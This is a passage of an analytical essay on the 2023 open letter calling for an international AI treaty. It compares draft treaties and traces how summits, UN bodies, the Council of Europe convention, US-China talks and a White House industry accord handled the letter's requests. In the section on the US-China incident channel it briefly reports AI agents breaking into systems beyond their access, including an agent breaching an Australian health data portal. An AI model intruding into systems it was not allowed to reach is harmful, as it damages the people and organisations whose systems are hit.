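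| **Monitoring body** | A compliance commission | An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission | An agency that the parties promise to negotiate | A technical body under an Executive Council, at first of the United States and China |
| **Consequence of breach** | None | Unknown | Reports to the UN Security Council; no fixed penalties | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then measures to disrupt the violator's AI development |
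| **Entry into force** | Not specified | Unknown | 60 days after the second ratification | In stages, beginning with transparency measures |
| **Withdrawal** | Not specified | Unknown | Six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten a state's supreme interests | No fixed end; meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

Miotti and Wasil's draft is binding and has precise thresholds, but it delegates very little, because its agency doesn't exist yet and the parties settle disputes by negotiation. It could enter into force between two countries with no large data centers. Its withdrawal clause comes from arms control treaties, and Abbott and colleagues note that such a clause lets each state judge for itself whether its reasons are good enough. MIRI's 2025 agreement goes furthest on delegation and penalties. A related version appears on the website of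 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article II* presumes that anyone who breaks the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent. *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for exemptions. If the council still had only two members, the United States and China, each would have a veto. The penalties have a similar weakness, since these two countries could put great pressure on anyone else but not easily on each other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, acknowledges that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They addressed these questions anyway, so a lack of legal training was no reason to leave them out.

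### Did vagueness help?

The letter kept the outline of TAISC: more than one threshold, a commission, and a joint laboratory that develops AI as well as studying its safety. It left out the parts that would have forced particular companies to stop what they were doing: both numbers, the laboratory's monopoly, and the absolute ban.

One explanation is that the organizers needed signatures. TAISC would have barred Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where two of the signatories held posts, from training any model above 10²³ FLOP, including models much weaker than the ones they already had. It also went well beyond Yoshua Bengio's condition that companies show that their large systems are safe. Several of the twelve prominent signatories would probably have refused to sign TAISC, or at least asked for changes.

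Vague wording is a familiar tactic to international lawyers. Abbott and colleagues observe that in treaties it is usually deliberate, not the result of bad drafting. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains that governments often prefer softer agreements because they are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and let parties with different interests compromise. The organizers of an open letter also have to hold a coalition together, and they have much less to offer in exchange for a concession.

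Supporters interpreted the letter's proposed treaty differently. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, later cited the letter's website in a forum comment as advocating "a treaty of non-development of superintelligence". None of the four components mentions superintelligence, and a treaty with a reporting threshold would do little to prevent it. The blog post *Why I signed the AI Treaty Open Letter* describes the letter as a call to treat advanced AI "with the concern it deserves" and gives solidarity with the other signatories as one reason for signing, which doesn't require agreement on specific figures.

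The March 2023 pause letter is some evidence against this explanation. It named a model and a minimum length for the pause and still got more than 30,000 signatures, so a specific demand doesn't necessarily drive supporters away. But a six-month pause is much easier to support than a permanent monopoly, and the organizers never asked anyone to sign TAISC, so nobody knows how many would have.

The less charitable reading is that the letter left governments with nothing to negotiate, because diplomats bargain over details such as numbers, exemptions, deadlines and votes. A minister could have agreed with all four components and still had no position to give a negotiating team. The signatories would also have had trouble objecting to a weak treaty. Governments could have agreed on a notification rule and a small research institute, then claimed to have met most of the letter's requests, and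 Bengio and Gary Marcus might have disagreed about whether they had.

This criticism goes a little too far, because the letter did ask for one practical step, a working group to write a treaty blueprint. Anyone who wanted more detail could also have turned to TAISC, as Miotti and Wasil did within weeks, listing it among the sources for their draft. But TAISC lacked the signatories' support, so a government that opened talks on the basis of it would have been negotiating over Bilge's ideas rather than the coalition's.

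Vagueness probably helped the organizers win signatures, but they left out more than they had to. They could have listed the three possible rules for developers who reach the threshold (report, prove safety or stop) and asked governments to choose one by a fixed date. Bengio, Marcus and the strictest supporters of a ban could all have signed that. Diplomats would then have known what the main dispute was about, and governments would have found it harder to claim that a token rule was enough.

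### Judging an open letter as a legal text

The organizers could answer these criticisms by saying that an open letter is meant to get a subject onto the agenda, and that lawyers can write the articles later. In the press release, reposted from PRWeb, the signatories urge governments to "actively engage in discussions around an AI treaty", without claiming that the text is finished.

This defense has some historical support. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948, and its language was fairly general. Governments later wrote many of its principles into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds its parties. Abbott and colleagues use this example to show how an area of law can harden over time, and they reject the idea that a more legalized agreement is always better.

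It's also doubtful that more detail would have persuaded governments that didn't want to restrict AI. MIRI's agreement is much more complete than the letter, yet Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, conceded in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist. They repeated this in the version they published in July 2026.

A useful agenda identifies the decisions that people have to make, and preferably when. The 2025 appeal for AI red lines did better on timing than the treaty letter. According to eWeek, it did not demand concrete next steps either, but it suggested a sequence in which states would draft red lines, scientists would publish verifiable standards, and international forums would endorse the red lines by 2026, with a binding treaty to follow. The treaty letter's organizers had a date for the working group, the Bletchley summit, but proposed no schedule for its work afterward.

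The letter is more specific about what the treaty should cover. Its signatories endorse a binding treaty instead of a voluntary code, thresholds that are measured in training compute and only go down, and some form of international monitoring. A government could not meet these demands with another declaration of principles. The letter is considerably more specific than the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, and specific enough to start a serious discussion.

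A letter meant to set an agenda therefore didn't need numbers, voting rules or conditions for entry into force, which diplomats can work out and would change anyway. But it should have raised two political questions that governments must answer before they can draft anything useful: whether a developer that reaches the threshold has to stop, and what happens to a state that lets its developers continue. Bilge had already answered the first in TAISC. The signatories could have raised each question in a sentence without agreeing on the answer. The letter is specific enough to rule out a purely voluntary agreement, but a state could ratify a treaty with all four components, break it openly and face no consequence under its terms.

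## What governments did with the request

No government set up the working group that the letter's signatories asked for. The organizers hoped for one at the Bletchley summit, but the summit ended on 2 November 2023 without one, and later summits didn't create one either. No minister or official is known to have replied to the letter, and press coverage seems to have been slight.

### The Bletchley Declaration

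Governments accepted much of the letter's reasoning. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They name misuse and loss of control as the main sources, and agree that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

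Governments drew a much weaker conclusion than the letter's signatories had. In their statement, they "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The statement uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times, which left little room for a new compliance commission. Countries could classify AI risks according to their own circumstances and laws, whereas the letter proposed universal thresholds.

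The governments also promised to support an international network of research on AI safety. This is the closest match to the joint laboratory, but a network links institutes that countries already pay for, and nobody pledged a budget, a building or staff. Instead of offering access to safe models, the governments welcomed efforts to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group recognized that governments and developers should work together to test models for safety. This was closer to what Yoshua Bengio had asked for in the press release, but it was a statement of intent, and China was not on the list.

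The British government also appointed Bengio, the letter's best-known signatory, to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Ministers told the UK Parliament about this when they described the summit's results and Britain's new AI Safety Institute. The report became the yearly *International AI Safety Report*, which summarizes evidence and by design recommends no policies. Governments had nobody working on a treaty.

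The organizers had left it very late to influence a summit that officials had been preparing for weeks. Lack of public concern was probably not the obstacle. PRWeb cites a poll in nine countries, commissioned by a British government body, in which most people in every country shared experts' worries about uncontrollable AI, cyberattacks and biological weapons. (Worrying about a danger isn't the same as wanting a treaty, of course.)

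The organizers most needed one government willing to convene the group. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other countries to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In December 1997, 122 of them did. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban did a lot of good because it covered so many other armies. A middle-sized country could have hosted talks on an AI treaty in the same way, but a treaty without the United States and China would have missed nearly all the largest training runs.

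### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

On the summit's first day, the UK government (2023) announced that countries had agreed on hosts for the next meetings. South Korea and Britain held the first in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the only summit promise that could stop a training run. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

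Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and bases them on danger rather than training compute. No outside body can force a company to keep its promise. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on identifying thresholds for severe risks. China didn't sign, and the countries set no numbers, so the agreement didn't start a common rule.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment and the public benefits of AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

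India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on using AI for economic development and giving more countries access to it. The letter also promised benefits for all, but it proposed giving countries access as part of a treaty that would limit the most dangerous AI development. The summit did not link access to such limits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

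Over a little more than two years, the summits moved further away from a treaty. The hosts at Bletchley made catastrophic risks the main subject, while the hosts in Paris and New Delhi made them one of many.

### The United Nations

The UN's advisory body on AI, which included the signatories Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng, published its final report in September 2024. The body considered an international agency much like the letter's compliance commission, but with powers to enforce rules on AI as well as monitor and verify compliance. It decided not to recommend one yet, but thought that countries might need such an agency if the risks became more serious.

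They did recommend a scientific panel and a regular policy discussion, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members report on the evidence but don't recommend policies, and their work excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States voting against. The discussion, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was scheduled to begin in Geneva in July 2026.

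Neither body can inspect a data center or set a binding rule. The scientific panel might still make a treaty easier to negotiate later, because governments that accept the same evidence have less to disagree about. The UN climate panel published its first report in 1990, and countries signed the climate convention two years later. But by 1990 many governments already wanted a climate convention, which isn't true of an AI treaty today.

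### A binding treaty with none of the four components

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding international treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it that September. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

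The convention deals with a different problem from the letter. Its parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a public office uses AI to decide who gets welfare payments, for example, the people affected should be able to learn enough about a decision to challenge it. Unfair decisions of this kind have little to do with how capable a model is. A simple program can wrongly reject thousands of claims, and a ban on large training runs wouldn't prevent that.

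More importantly, the convention generally doesn't cover research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use. A company could train the most powerful model in the world and, in most cases, have no duties under the convention until it offered the model to someone. A compute threshold applies during training, which the convention generally leaves out. The convention also excludes national defense, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

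Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's main duties to private companies directly or address the risks in some other suitable way. The parties report on what they have done at a conference of all the parties, and each country provides its own oversight. There are no international inspectors, so this is much weaker than the monitoring the letter asked for. The convention also doesn't create a joint laboratory or guarantee anyone access to safe models.

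In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention has high obligation, low precision and low delegation, much like a treaty that simply copied the letter's four components. This helps explain how so many governments could sign. It also shows that "binding" was the easier part of the letter's request, since countries would accept legal duties on AI as long as those duties didn't determine who may build the most capable models.

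### The United States and China

The two countries whose agreement matters most started talking about AI more seriously in September 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a "US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" at a summit in Washington. Its task is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

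US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻. The two governments planned the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. By early December, no confirmation had been found that this round took place, though it may have.

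Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, both governments had put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

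#### What the incident channel could do

The planned US-China AI incident channel is more practical. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese computers, the US government could warn China before Chinese officials mistook the break-in for an attack. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes such an incident easy to imagine. An OpenAI agent also breached a health data portal in Australia, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

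In the same article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it has warnings to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on how severe an incident must be before one alerts the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agreed severity level would be a kind of threshold, but unlike the letter's, it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

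Neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested they might discuss how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of biological and cyber weapons. Sharing test methods would not require the joint laboratory but would serve one of its purposes.

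#### Is this the start of a treaty?

The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 when they agreed on a hotline in June 1963. They signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, but it came from those negotiations, not from the hotline. The United States and China, by contrast, aren't known to be negotiating any limit on AI capabilities.

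The United States and China also disagree about where such negotiations should take place. Yeni Şafak reports that China wants the UN to have a central role, while Trump, in remarks quoted by VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

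Computing power is a point of conflict between the US and Chinese governments. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Under the letter's first component, both countries would have accepted the same computing thresholds. The export controls instead limit only China and give it a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

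### The White House accord

Four days after the Washington summit, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Trump called it morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

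On 3 December they met with administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum standards for its controls in place, and will "aim to" have the independent committee review whether it is complying.

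These steps are quicker and more definite than any the summits produced, and they address a danger that had become real by 2026. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason not to be too strict. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment at most. The accord also covers only American companies, so it can't reassure China, and it doesn't limit how large a model anyone can train.

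The accord shares one feature with the compliance commission, monitoring by outsiders. If the auditors do good work, they could develop methods that international inspectors might one day use. They could also make a treaty less likely if governments decide that self-regulation works well enough.

### What later open letters asked for

The next large appeals for international limits came in the fall of 2025. That September, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits with robust enforcement. According to eWeek, the harms they had in mind included engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. That list is broader than the one most people would draw from the treaty letter. Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline.

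Only the last of the four components returned in a recognizable form, and the red lines appeal made it stricter by adding enforcement to monitoring. Its signatories replaced compute thresholds with bans on particular uses and behaviors. This avoids having to choose a number and then lower it, but it brings back the difficulty of judging a system before it is built.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and it soon had more than 100,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. They didn't ask for a treaty or any of the letter's four components. Their demand is stricter than the letter's in one way, because a developer that reached the forbidden point would clearly have to stop.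 The statement doesn't specify where that point is or who would decide that a company had reached it.

Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in July 2026. Its title suggests that, like the pause letter of March 2023, it was concerned with the speed of development. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned about losing control of superintelligence, US Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. That would be a national law, which is easier to demand than a treaty but wouldn't bind China.

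The joint laboratory and access to safe models have mostly disappeared from these appeals. The idea of a joint laboratory continues in Europe's publicly funded AI projects, mainly as industrial policy. Compute thresholds still appear in American and EU law and in draft treaties such as the one by Scher and colleagues. The letter's incentives for countries to accept restraint have thus faded more than its restrictions. The appeals may be clearer as a result, but they leave out much of what a diplomat would need to persuade a reluctant government.

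### Did the letter influence anyone?

There is no public evidence that the letter changed any text a government later agreed to. Several of these efforts had started before it. The Council of Europe's negotiators had been at work since 2022, and the UN announced its advisory body a few days before the organizers' press release. The AI incidents of 2026 gave the American and Chinese governments a much more obvious reason to set up an alert channel than a three-year-old letter did.

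Officials seldom credit open letters, so the lack of a citation is only weak evidence that this one had no effect. The letter could also have influenced governments through its signatories. Several governments listened to Bengio, and Tallinn and Zeng took part in the UN body's work. But all three were already well known and had their own views on AI risk, and nothing published so far shows that signing the letter changed what they told officials.

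The available evidence of influence is among campaigners and researchers. Miotti and Wasil listed TAISC as a source for their treaty, and Scholefield and colleagues included it in their review. Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, lists AITreaty.org and PauseAI Global among the coalition's ten member organizations. The original Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. The coalition hopes to persuade Trump to lead a global treaty.

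Most of these traces lead back to TAISC, Bilge or the website, and hardly any to the letter's own wording. The letter's one-sentence components contain few details, such as numbers or voting rules, that someone writing a treaty could borrow. A more detailed letter might have influenced later drafts more, although the governments that met at Bletchley would probably have ignored it too.
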